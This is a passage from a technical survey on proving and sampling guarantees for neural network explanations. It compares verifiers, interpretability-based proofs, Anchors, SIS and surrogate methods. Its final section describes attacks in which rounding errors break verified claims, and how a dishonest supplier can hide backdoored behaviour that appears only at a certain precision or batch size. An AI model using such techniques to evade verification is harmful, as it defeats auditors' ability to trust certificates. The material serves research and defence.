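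Narrowing the input region can eliminate the error. If the input stays within 0.01 of 0.5, every ReLU in the four blocks is stable, and both methods give the exact range, −0.31 to 1.31. This is one reason many published explanations use a very small ε.

The exact problem can be easy even when the bounds are loose. The four blocks contain eight ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives 256 combinations, but only nine of these can occur. A solver that discards impossible cases would find the exact range almost immediately.

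### The largest networks explained so far

Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which classifies the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. It has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and two residual blocks, which add their input to their output. Its first layer produces 2,048 values, against 900 in the largest network of their main comparison. They used a radius of 2/255, or two steps of brightness. They treated each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, so freeing a pixel freed all three of its colour values.

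| Stage of FAME | Pixels freed | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy round | 5.5 | 1,018.5 | 51 s |
| Repeated rounds | 476.4 | 547.6 | 1,935 s |
| Full pipeline | 240.8 | 783.2 | not reported |

A single round frees almost none of the image because the initial bounds are too loose. Repeated rounds, which limit how many further pixels may change at once, free nearly half the image but take 32 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

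In the last row, the average number of freed pixels falls from 476 to 241, even though the pipeline's final tests can only free more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the drop. They describe the lower figure as an average "across the full dataset", so the two averages may cover different images. An explanation contains about half of the image if the first figure is right, and about three quarters if the second is.

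Nobody knows how many of those pixels the network needs, because VeriX+ with an exact verifier consistently timed out or ran out of memory. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute the gap between their explanations and minimal ones mainly to loose bounds, and expect tighter methods such as α-CROWN to reduce it. The network's developers had trained it on adversarial examples at the same radius, so the result may not hold for a network of the same size trained without them.

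De Palma and colleagues produced formal explanations for networks much larger than ResNet-2B, with about 230,000 ReLUs, though those explanations were not proven minimal either.

### Training a network for verification

Developers who control the training can make a network easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues did so by including interval bounds in the training objective. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) goes further and builds a sound approximation into the model. The main part of the network, which can be any size, computes a list of intermediate values. Two much simpler functions of the input set a lower and an upper limit for each value, and the network clips any value outside them. A final linear layer turns the clipped values into the output.

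A verifier can then ignore the large part of the network. Suppose the margin is 2z − 1, where z is a clipped value with lower limit 0.3 + 0.4·x1, and x1 is between −1 and 1. With x1 held at 1, z is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.4. {x1} is therefore a sufficient explanation, regardless of the size of the network that computes z.

If the limits are linear functions and the claim consists of linear inequalities, the check takes polynomial time. During training, the program searches for counterexamples on the approximation and makes the smallest change to the final layer that removes the ones it has stored. If a last search finds none, the trained model satisfies the claim, apart from possible rounding errors, which Francobaldi and Lombardi leave to future work. Models trained this way were slightly less accurate than baselines that corrected the training data and the predictions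 instead.

Francobaldi and Lombardi used the method to enforce rules chosen in advance, such as linear constraints on the outputs. They excluded claims about small changes to individual inputs and did not compute explanations. The example above shows that their architecture could support explanations, but nobody has shown how small the explanations would be in practice.

Another option is to make only some decisions verifiable. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, combine a large network with several small ones for yes-or-no decisions. The combined model outputs "yes" if any of the networks does. Each small network has binary inputs and units, so a program can compile it exactly into a decision diagram. Any set of features that guarantees a "yes" from one small network also guarantees a "yes" from the whole model,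 whatever the large network outputs. When only the large network outputs "yes", the system flags the decision as unverified.

The small networks must be very small because compilation time grows quickly with the number of inputs. Compiling a network with ten hidden units took 3.5 seconds for 15 inputs, 102.5 seconds for 20 and 2,693 seconds for 25. Brassart and Simon report that the small networks account for over 94% of decisions on some datasets. This figure presumably covers only positive decisions, because a "no" requires every part to output "no", including the large network. If "yes" means approving a loan, refused applicants get no formal explanation.

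The design also prevents the large network from correcting the small networks' false positives. In tuning runs on a diabetes dataset, the full model identified 81% of positive cases and the three small networks identified 72% on their own, but the small networks also labelled 27% of negative cases as positive. Penalising these errors more heavily during training reduces them, but it also reduces coverage. The best F1 score in these runs, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with the 0.76 that Brassart and Simon give for a neural network on the same data, although they say that the method preserves accuracy.

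### Shorter proofs from a network's mechanism

A verifier normally treats the weights as arbitrary numbers when proving a claim about a network. Someone who knows which algorithm the network has learned might prove the same claim in fewer steps. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the weights, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used it to shorten proofs.

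They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has only 8,320 parameters (matrix entries) and a single attention layer, which computes a weighted mix of the four numbers. The claim is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, not an explanation of one prediction.

The networks learned to copy the largest number to the output. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so the largest number dominates. Gross and colleagues proved that such a network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three distinct numbers, which greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Other proofs use more of the mechanism and check even fewer cases.

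| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction for shared variables | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show the same loss of dependencies that makes interval bounds loose. When two parts of a score depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues move that number's average effect from one part into the other before minimising each part. This doubles the proved accuracy.

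Errors also compound, even in a one-layer network. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst-case combination of the small errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. They suggest, among other options, replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be sound.

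A proof can also test whether an explanation of a mechanism is complete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their program builds an idealised network from the proposed explanation, finds a lower bound on its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. An incorrect explanation makes the resulting accuracy bound weaker but never false. The proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound.

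In both projects, people had to work out the mechanism and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the values in many layers of a network as combinations of one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error of this description layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error in the layer,

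where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The chained blocks above follow the same pattern with K = 3, which is how an interval error of 12 becomes 3 × 12 + 3 = 39.

Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, since the proof treats each neuron as if only its largest feature mattered. In a standard crosscoder, that feature makes up 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in accuracy of description. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds are informative for a single layer of ordinary neurons, but for the full model they are *vacuous* (too loose to exclude anything).

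### Circuits with a proved error

A *circuit* is a part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other for every input in a region. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and use a verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. The search for a circuit works like the deletion algorithm, but removes parts of the network instead of input features.

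The table gives average circuit sizes, in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains images for guiding aircraft on the ground. "Robust" is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
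| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust, and they are only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. But each proved circuit takes about 50 minutes to compute on CIFAR-10.

Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for features, because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, whereas adding a feature to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a circuit has three components that compute x2, x1 and x1, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of x1 does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the circuit must also stay faithful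 as the removed components' values vary over a wide enough range, provided that every combination of those values counts as possible.

A proved circuit is also a sound approximation of the network. If each of its scores is within δ of the network's, its margin is within 2δ of the network's margin, so a set of features that keeps the circuit's margin above 2δ is also sufficient for the network. One could analyse the full network once, then use the smaller circuit to explain several predictions in the same region. Hadad and colleagues do not try this. It would not extend the method to networks that verifiers cannot handle, because the initial proof would still have to cover the full network.

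### Language models and frontier systems

None of these works gives a sufficient explanation, a useful accuracy bound or a proved circuit for a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable systems. The transformers with useful whole-model bounds have 8,320 parameters. The bound for the 33-million-parameter story model is vacuous, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the story model. Hadad and colleagues expect proofs about circuits to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but they acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

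Text also makes the region harder to describe. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that linear bounds can handle categories if each possible value gets its own input, set to 1 when that value is present and 0 otherwise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, freeing one word would free 50,000 inputs. The bounds would have to cover every blend of those words, including inputs that no text could produce.

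## Comparing the guarantees with those of sampling

Sampling avoids these limits because it only has to run the model, which can be of any size. The user draws inputs at random, checks the prediction on each one and counts the failures. Sampling can also give a proved guarantee, but only about how often a claim fails, whereas a sound approximation can prove that the claim never fails in the region.

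### What a clean sample proves

Suppose we fix a set of features at their actual values and draw the others at random from a chosen distribution. Let p be the probability that the prediction changes on one draw. The probability that n independent draws all keep the prediction is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at least η, this is at most (1 − η)ⁿ, which is no more than δ when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − η).

For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so 2,995 draws are enough. If all of them keep the prediction, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% describes the procedure, in the sense that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, a run with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. Unlike a claim of sufficiency, a statistical claim can allow for a failure. A test planned from the start to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 draws for the same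 guarantee.

The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of features or the size of the model. But at 95% confidence it is about 3/η, so no finite sample can establish a failure rate of zero. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey defines sufficiency as a probability of exactly 1 that the prediction stays the same, which is the limit that larger samples approach. If only one of N equally likely inputs fails, finding it with 95% confidence takes about 3N random draws. Running the model once on every input takes a third as many runs and is certain to find it.

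On the three-input network, sampling quickly shows that the claim about {x1, x2} is false. With both fixed at 1, the margin is 0.5 + 0.6·x3, which is zero or less when x3 is at most −5/6, or 1/12 of the interval from −1 to 1. If x3 is uniform, the chance of missing every failure is 42% with 10 draws and about 7% with 30.

Other failures are far too rare to find by random sampling. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Every weight has the same size w, and each feature can move by up to ε. If every feature moves fully in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 3,072·w·ε. Uniform random noise mostly cancels out, so it changes the margin with a standard deviation of only 32·w·ε. If the margin starts at 1,536·w·ε, some inputs in the region flip the prediction, but random noise reaches one only if it lowers the margin by at least 48 standard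 deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, puts the probability of this below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.

In this example, a sample with no failures supports a true, even very cautious, statement about the failure rate. Yet an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can immediately write down a counterexample. Whether that matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs.

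### What the guarantee depends on

A sampling guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the draws. The set {x1, x2} fails on 1/12 of draws when x3 is uniform between −1 and 1, on all draws when x3 is between −1 and −0.9, and on none when x3 is between −0.8 and 1. A proof of sufficiency covers the whole region, so it holds for every distribution over it.

The draws must also be independent of the choice of explanation. A search that tries many sets and keeps whichever passes will sometimes keep a bad set by luck. Suppose the deletion algorithm uses random samples to test each of 784 pixels. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5%, each test can have only a 784th of that chance. The formula then requires 9,656 new draws per test, about three times as many as before. The correction is practical because the number of draws per test grows only with the logarithm of the number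 of tests, but the stated confidence is invalid without it.

A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, but a set that usually keeps the prediction may stop doing so. In the earlier model that returns b if a is 1 and c if a is 0, fixing c alone keeps the prediction for 75% of inputs, while fixing both a and c keeps it for only 50%. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop even though a much smaller set would keep the prediction often enough.

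### Explanations that hold with high probability

Some researchers adopt the weaker claim deliberately. Marques-Silva does so in his 2022 survey because formal explanations are often too large for people to take in. He defines a probabilistic explanation as a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability while the others vary at random. At a threshold of 1, this is an ordinary sufficient explanation. In his example, a decision tree has five yes-or-no features, and the third and fifth together are a minimal explanation. Fixing the fifth alone keeps the prediction in 14 of the 16 combinations of the other features, or 87.5%, so a user who accepts a threshold of 85% can report one feature instead of two.

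For a decision tree, a program can compute these probabilities exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. For general yes-or-no circuits, deciding whether a probabilistic explanation of a given size exists is, as far as complexity theorists know, much harder than an NP-complete problem. With sampling, the user can quickly estimate the probability for a given set, but still has to find a good set to test.

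The Anchors method uses sampling to search for such sets. It looks for a rule that the explained input satisfies, such as "no hair and no milk", and estimates the rule's *precision*, the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the same prediction. The altered inputs come from a distribution that the user supplies or accepts by default. Anchors guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the precision is above a chosen threshold, often 95%. At that threshold, the prediction can still change for up to one in twenty of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

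The sufficient input subsets (SIS) method, from Carter and colleagues, searches for a small set of features that keeps the model's score for the class above a threshold when every other feature is masked, usually with a neutral value such as the average. The guarantee covers only that one masked input, so even a perfect search gives no failure rate over other inputs.

### How often heuristic sets are truly sufficient

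Bassan and colleagues tested whether the sets from Anchors and SIS were sufficient in the worst-case sense. They used 100 images from each dataset and compared the results with those of their own refinement method.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors: sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Anchors: average time | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
| SIS: sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| SIS: average time | 323 s | 554 s | 95 s |
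| Refinement: sufficient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refinement: average time | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |

At least three quarters of the heuristic sets did not pass, even though the regions were tiny. Anyone who reads an Anchors rule as a guarantee for every input will usually be wrong.

Anchors does not guarantee worst-case sufficiency, however, and the test did not measure precision, so it does not show whether the rules met their own specification. The two methods also consider different changes. For images, Anchors usually replaces whole patches, while the test allowed every free pixel to shift slightly in the most damaging direction. As the linear example shows, an explanation can fail in that worst case and still hold under almost all random noise. The figures may also be slightly too low. If the check used the same incomplete verifier as the other experiments, some sets that did not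 pass may have been sufficient but unproved.

Anchors was about 200 to 73,000 times faster than refinement, but SIS took more than twice as long as refinement on MNIST, so giving up the guarantee does not always save time.

In a separate experiment on traffic signs, Bassan and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell inside the area that human annotators had marked as the sign. The proportion was 93% for their method and 60% for Anchors, and they conclude that their explanations focus more tightly on the object. That may make the explanations easier to accept, but it is different from being faithful to the model. If a network relied on the background, a faithful explanation would fall outside the sign.

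### Regions where a surrogate can be trusted

A local surrogate such as LIME's does not show how far from the explained input its formula still applies. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, search for a box around the input in which the surrogate nearly always matches the model. They call an input faithful if the surrogate's output differs from the model's by less than a tolerance, and the *purity* of a box is the share of its volume that is faithful. Their method returns a box that has at least a chosen purity with a chosen confidence, such as 99% for both.

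The method alternates between proposing a box and testing it:

1. Draw random inputs and label each one faithful or unfaithful.
2. Find a large box that contains the explained input and no known unfaithful one.
3. Draw new inputs from the box. If all are faithful, accept the box. If not, add the failures to the known ones and return to step 2.

The number of draws in step 3 comes from the same formula as before. A single test for 99% purity at 99% confidence needs 459 clean draws. Since the method may test many boxes, Havasi and colleagues make each successive test stricter, so that the total probability of a wrong pass stays at 1%. They also build the box by starting with one feature at a time and then merging the results, because searching all the features at once would leave large areas unsampled.

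Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest takes a number of model runs that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their method looks for a large box, which may not be the largest. On five tabular datasets with 4 to 30 features, its average number of runs ranged from 13,000 to 245,000. On the 30-feature dataset, with a linear surrogate, the typical box had about 10¹⁵ times the volume of one grown greedily from the centre, which is equivalent to making each of the 30 sides only about three times as long.

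The boxes can show that an explanation is misleading. Havasi and colleagues took surrogates that gave zero weight to an important feature and compared two models, one that used the feature and one that ignored it. The box was much narrower along that feature for the model that used it. For one test point, the box was also narrow for the model that ignored the feature, because the method does not always find the largest box. A wide box is therefore good evidence that the surrogate can be trusted along a feature, but a narrow box may only mean that the method missed a larger one.

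The permitted 1% of unfaithful inputs can all fill one corner of the box, and the surrogate would then be wrong for everyone whose data fall there. Havasi and colleagues report that the measured purity was usually about 99.99%, which makes such a corner smaller but does not rule it out.

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) aim for a stronger property. They look for the largest cube centred on the explained input in which the surrogate's fidelity, or another measure of quality, is above a threshold at every point. The search doubles the cube's width after each success and tries a smaller cube after each failure. It tests only the part of each cube outside the last one that passed, either by sampling uniformly or by concentrating on places where fidelity has been low. A user can then apply the same explanation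 to other inputs in the cube instead of computing a new one for each.

With a limited number of draws, this too can only be established with some probability. For uniform sampling with Q draws, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the chance of overestimating the lowest fidelity by more than ε is at most

exp(−Q·F),

where F is the share of the tested region in which fidelity is within ε of its minimum. We can try this on the three-input network by using the margin as the measure of quality, with x1 and x2 fixed at 1. The lowest margin is −0.1, and it stays within 0.1 of that on 1/12 of the interval for x3. For Q = 30 the bound is exp(−2.5), or 8.2%, close to the exact chance of 7.4% that all 30 draws miss that part.

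We needed F to compute this bound, and we got it from the network's formula. Someone who can only query the model does not know F. Dhurandhar and colleagues say their bounds can be estimated in practice, but the estimate depends on samples that may have missed a narrow dip in fidelity. In the linear example with 3,072 features, F would be so small that the bound would exclude nothing. A guarantee region supports a weaker claim, but its confidence level does not depend on any unknown quantity.

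Randomized smoothing, a related technique for certifying robustness, also only needs to query the model. As Dhurandhar and colleagues point out, it certifies a smoothed version of the model, which averages predictions over random noise. Someone who deploys the original model cannot rely on that certificate.

### Error bounds for sampled SHAP values

A SHAP value is an average, so sampling suits it well. To estimate the value of x1, we can draw random orders of the features, record how much x1 changes the output when it joins in each order, and take the mean. If every contribution lies in an interval of width r, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of orders is at least

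r²·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

On the three-input network, linear bounds proved that the contribution of x1 is between 0 and 0.5. To estimate it by sampling with an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, we need 4,612 random orders, each of which takes two runs of the model. The number of orders needed does not depend on the number of features, whereas the work of exact enumeration doubles with each extra feature.

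The width r has to be a valid bound, so it can't be taken from the largest contribution seen so far, because the contribution for a rare coalition might be far larger. If a classifier outputs probabilities, a bound follows from the fact that they lie between 0 and 1. For an unbounded score, the width may have to come from a sound approximation. Bound propagation can then supply the range, and sampling can estimate the average within it.

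Newer estimators need fewer runs. LeverageSHAP, for example, is provably accurate with high probability after a number of runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The bound is tightest when the model's output is close to a sum of separate contributions from the features, and it weakens as interactions between features become more important. To guarantee a specific error in advance, users would need to know how strong those interactions are.

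### A rigorous proof about the wrong model

Some methods apply exact reasoning to a surrogate trained on samples. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) does this for models too complex to encode as logical formulas. It samples inputs near the explained one, labels them with the model's predictions, and trains a random forest to reproduce the labels. It then translates the forest exactly into logic, and a solver lists minimal sufficient explanations and minimal changes that would flip the prediction. If the model itself has a manageable encoding, as some networks with binary values do, ASTERYX can use that directly, so its proofs apply to the model rather than to a surrogate.

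The example in *ASTERYX* is a neural network that predicts a US politician's party from 16 yes-or-no votes. Its surrogate, a forest of three trees, agrees with the network on 91.66% of inputs near the explained one. We can check from the published formulas that the votes on physicians' fees and on aid to El Salvador form a minimal explanation for the forest. With both fixed, two of the three trees predict "Democrat" whatever the other 14 votes are.

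This proof does not carry over to the network, because it covers only the approximation. The two models disagree on some inputs, and those inputs may match the explanation. At best, the agreement rate bounds how often the explanation fails for the network. Suppose the models disagree with probability α under some distribution, and an input matches the explanation with probability q. The models disagree on every matching input where the network fails, so the network's failure rate among matching inputs is at most α/q.

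If all voting records are equally likely, a quarter of them match the two fixed votes. If the 8.34% disagreement rate held across all records, the explanation could fail for the network on up to 33% of matching inputs. With four or more fixed votes, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Even this calculation rests on a generous assumption, because Boumazouza and colleagues measured agreement near the explained input, while the explanation also covers records in which all 14 other votes differ.

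Boumazouza and colleagues report that agreement is generally around 95%. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022), which describes a closely related method, notes that the surrogate approximates the model only near the explained input. Marques-Silva calls it a conjecture that explanations transfer from the surrogate to the model. When he wrote his 2022 survey, nobody had shown in practice that these explanations were accurate enough for the complex model.

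A surrogate's explanation can still be a useful candidate for explaining the network. The two fixed votes leave only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible records, so running the network on all of them would show whether the explanation holds. With more features, one could test the set on the network with a verifier or with 2,995 random draws. Checking a proposed change that flips the surrogate's prediction takes only one run of the network.

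A guarantee region only partly solves the problem. Suppose a surrogate and a model predict the same class on 99% of a box, and a proof shows that the surrogate predicts one class throughout it. The model then predicts that class on at least 99% of the box. But fixing a continuous feature at an exact value leaves a slice with no volume, so the surrogate could disagree with the model on the whole slice without reducing the purity of the box.

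### What a fidelity score can support

Fidelity scores such as R² summarise how closely a surrogate follows the model on average, so they only weakly limit how often large errors occur. On the three-input network, the linear surrogate has a root-mean-square error of about 0.11. It predicts the wrong class at (1, 1, −1), where its error is 0.165. The root-mean-square error alone implies only that errors at least this large affect no more than 0.11²/0.165², or about 44%, of inputs.

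People also use fidelity to judge whether an explanation has captured what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this by training linear surrogates to imitate neural networks that predict a number. On medical insurance data, the surrogate closely matched the network's predictions, with an R² of 0.92, but it predicted the true costs less well than an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. Against the true costs, R² was 0.67 for the surrogate, 0.78 for the ordinary linear model and 0.87 for the network.

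Fidelity also varied with the population. On California house prices, it was about 0.65 in middle-income areas, where the network was trained, but 0.289 in the 10% of areas with the lowest incomes. It was again about 0.65 in the highest-income areas. Despite the similar score, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network in the highest-income areas and worse in the middle-income ones. Eshbaugh's study is small and concerns fit to the data, not sufficient explanations, but it gives a practical reason to report fidelity separately for each group of inputs that will receive explanations.

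### Where sampling is the better choice

Many users cannot apply a sound approximation because they can access the model only through a company's interface, which returns predictions but not the weights that bound propagation needs. Sampling works through such an interface with a few thousand queries, each of which takes as much computation as ordinary use of the model. Formal methods cannot yet handle the largest language models, so in practice explanations of those models have either a statistical guarantee or none.

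Sampling can also cover more realistic changes to the input. A proof on images may cover brightness shifts of 0.01, while a sample can include different lighting, stickers or weather. For someone deciding whether to use a traffic-sign classifier, a failure rate below 0.1% on realistic photographs may be more useful than certainty about imperceptible noise.

Realistic samples for testing a sufficient explanation are hard to obtain because they must match the explained input on the fixed features. If those features are 200 pixels of a photograph, another photograph is unlikely to have exactly the same values there, so the user has to generate the remaining pixels artificially. The guarantee then covers the generator's images. Applying it to real images requires assuming that the generated ones resemble them, and this assumption remains untested even if none of the samples changes the prediction.

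Average-case questions, such as how often a change of address would alter a bank's loan decisions, need to be answered with averages. One strange counterexample is weak evidence of that frequency, and a bound over all inputs would probably be too loose to help.

The failures that sampling cannot rule out matter more when they do serious damage or when someone benefits from causing them. A system that makes a million decisions a day at a failure rate just under 0.1% can fail almost 1,000 times a day. Fraudsters who can try many inputs also won't draw them from the distribution the tester sampled.

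### Choosing a method

| Method | Claim | Holds for | Access | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | A set is sufficient and minimal | Every input in the region | Parameters | Exponential in the worst case | Runs out of time |
| Sound approximation | A set is sufficient | Every input in the region | Parameters | Seconds to hours per explanation | Keeps unnecessary features |
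| Clean random sample | A set fails on fewer than 0.1% of draws | The chosen distribution, with 95% confidence | Queries | 2,995 runs | Misses rare failures or uses the wrong distribution |
| Anchors | A rule's precision is above a threshold | Its altered inputs, with stated confidence | Queries | About a second or less in the 2025 test | Users read the rule as a worst-case claim |
| SIS | The class score stays high with other features hidden | One masked input | Queries | 95 to 554 s in the 2025 test | Other inputs behave differently |
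| Guarantee region | A surrogate matches the model on 99% of a box | Share of volume, with 99% confidence | Queries | 13,000 to 245,000 runs | Failures cluster in one part of the box |
| Trust region | A surrogate's fidelity is above a threshold | Every input in a cube, with a probability that depends on an unknown share | Queries | A query budget set by the user | Misses narrow dips in fidelity |
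| Sampled SHAP value | An estimate is within a tolerance | An average over coalitions, with stated confidence | Queries | 4,612 random orders in the example | The assumed range is too narrow |
| Proof on a sampled surrogate | A set is sufficient for the surrogate | Every input, but only for the surrogate | Queries | Training a surrogate and running a solver | The model disagrees with the surrogate |

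A sound approximation is the right tool when a single failure matters, for example when an attacker may choose the input or a regulator requires a claim without exceptions. It is practical only if the user has the network's parameters, the network is small enough for the bounds to be useful, and the input region includes the changes that matter.

Sampling is usually the better choice for estimating a failure rate or an average contribution, or when the model is available only through queries. Reported results should include the distribution, the number of draws, the number of failures and the number of sets tried, because the confidence level means little without them.

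When both approaches are possible, it often makes sense to find a candidate explanation by sampling and then check it with a sound verifier. Anchors can find a small set of features in about a second, and a verifier can test it with a single query instead of the hundreds that the deletion algorithm needs. If the proof succeeds, deletion can start from this set rather than from all the features. If it fails, the user can add features until a proof succeeds. The final guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so the candidate doesn't need one.

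## Checking that the guarantee holds for the model in use

A verifier proves a claim about a mathematical function, but people use a program that approximates this function on particular hardware, often after another program has rescaled the input. An explanation that is correct for the function can therefore be false for the system in use. Aviation authorities recognise a similar gap in ordinary software. Urban and Miné explain that the authorities' standard does not accept a proof about source code as valid for the compiled program unless the compilation process is itself certified.

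### How rounding can make an explanation false

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again.

Take the three-input network, explained at (1, 1, 1) with a radius of ε = 1.8. On paper, {x1, x2} is sufficient there. The worst case is x3 = −0.8, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02. Now suppose that a developer adds 2²⁴ to the first ReLU's output and subtracts it again later, which leaves the function the same on paper. At (1, 1, −0.8), a single-precision program that works from left to right has to compute

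2²⁴ + 2 − 1.5 − 2²⁴ − 0.48.

The first sum is exact. Subtracting 1.5 should give 2²⁴ + 0.5, but the nearest single-precision number is 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0, so the computed margin is −0.48 instead of 0.02. This changes the prediction, so {x1, x2} is not sufficient for this program. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives the correct margin, as does single precision if the program subtracts 2²⁴ before 1.5.

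Rounding can flip a prediction only when the margin is smaller than the accumulated error. Without the large constant, the rounding errors at this input are below one millionth, so a margin of 0.02 is safe.

### Attacks on proved claims

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such small margins in ordinary trained networks without changing any weights. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove the prediction robust, and used the verifier to find the image in the region with the lowest margin. They then made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until the running network misclassified it. They found such misclassified images for five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution. Each rounds differently and needed its own search.

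Jia and Rinard also prove that nearly every network has such inputs. If a continuous network classifies some input robustly and does not put every input in the same class, then for any positive threshold, however small, there is an input whose lowest margin in the region is positive but below that threshold.

Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that ordinary images rarely produce values that close to zero. He tested a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change and approves an input if its margin exceeds that bound times ε. The certifier is formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either. Murray found counterexamples on all three image classifiers he tried, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found none when he searched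 the certified test images at the radii the certifier's developers had used, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

He then added one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer, much like the 2²⁴ above. Test accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search now found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, it found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. Rounding seems to be a minor risk for an honestly trained network, but a serious one if the supplier of the weights has a reason to cheat.

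Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a dishonest supplier could make a network's behaviour depend on how its arithmetic is carried out. They gave an MNIST network an extra unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and they used it to switch on hidden behaviour. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. A second network responded to the order of additions, which can depend on how many images the program processes at once. In PyTorch on a graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

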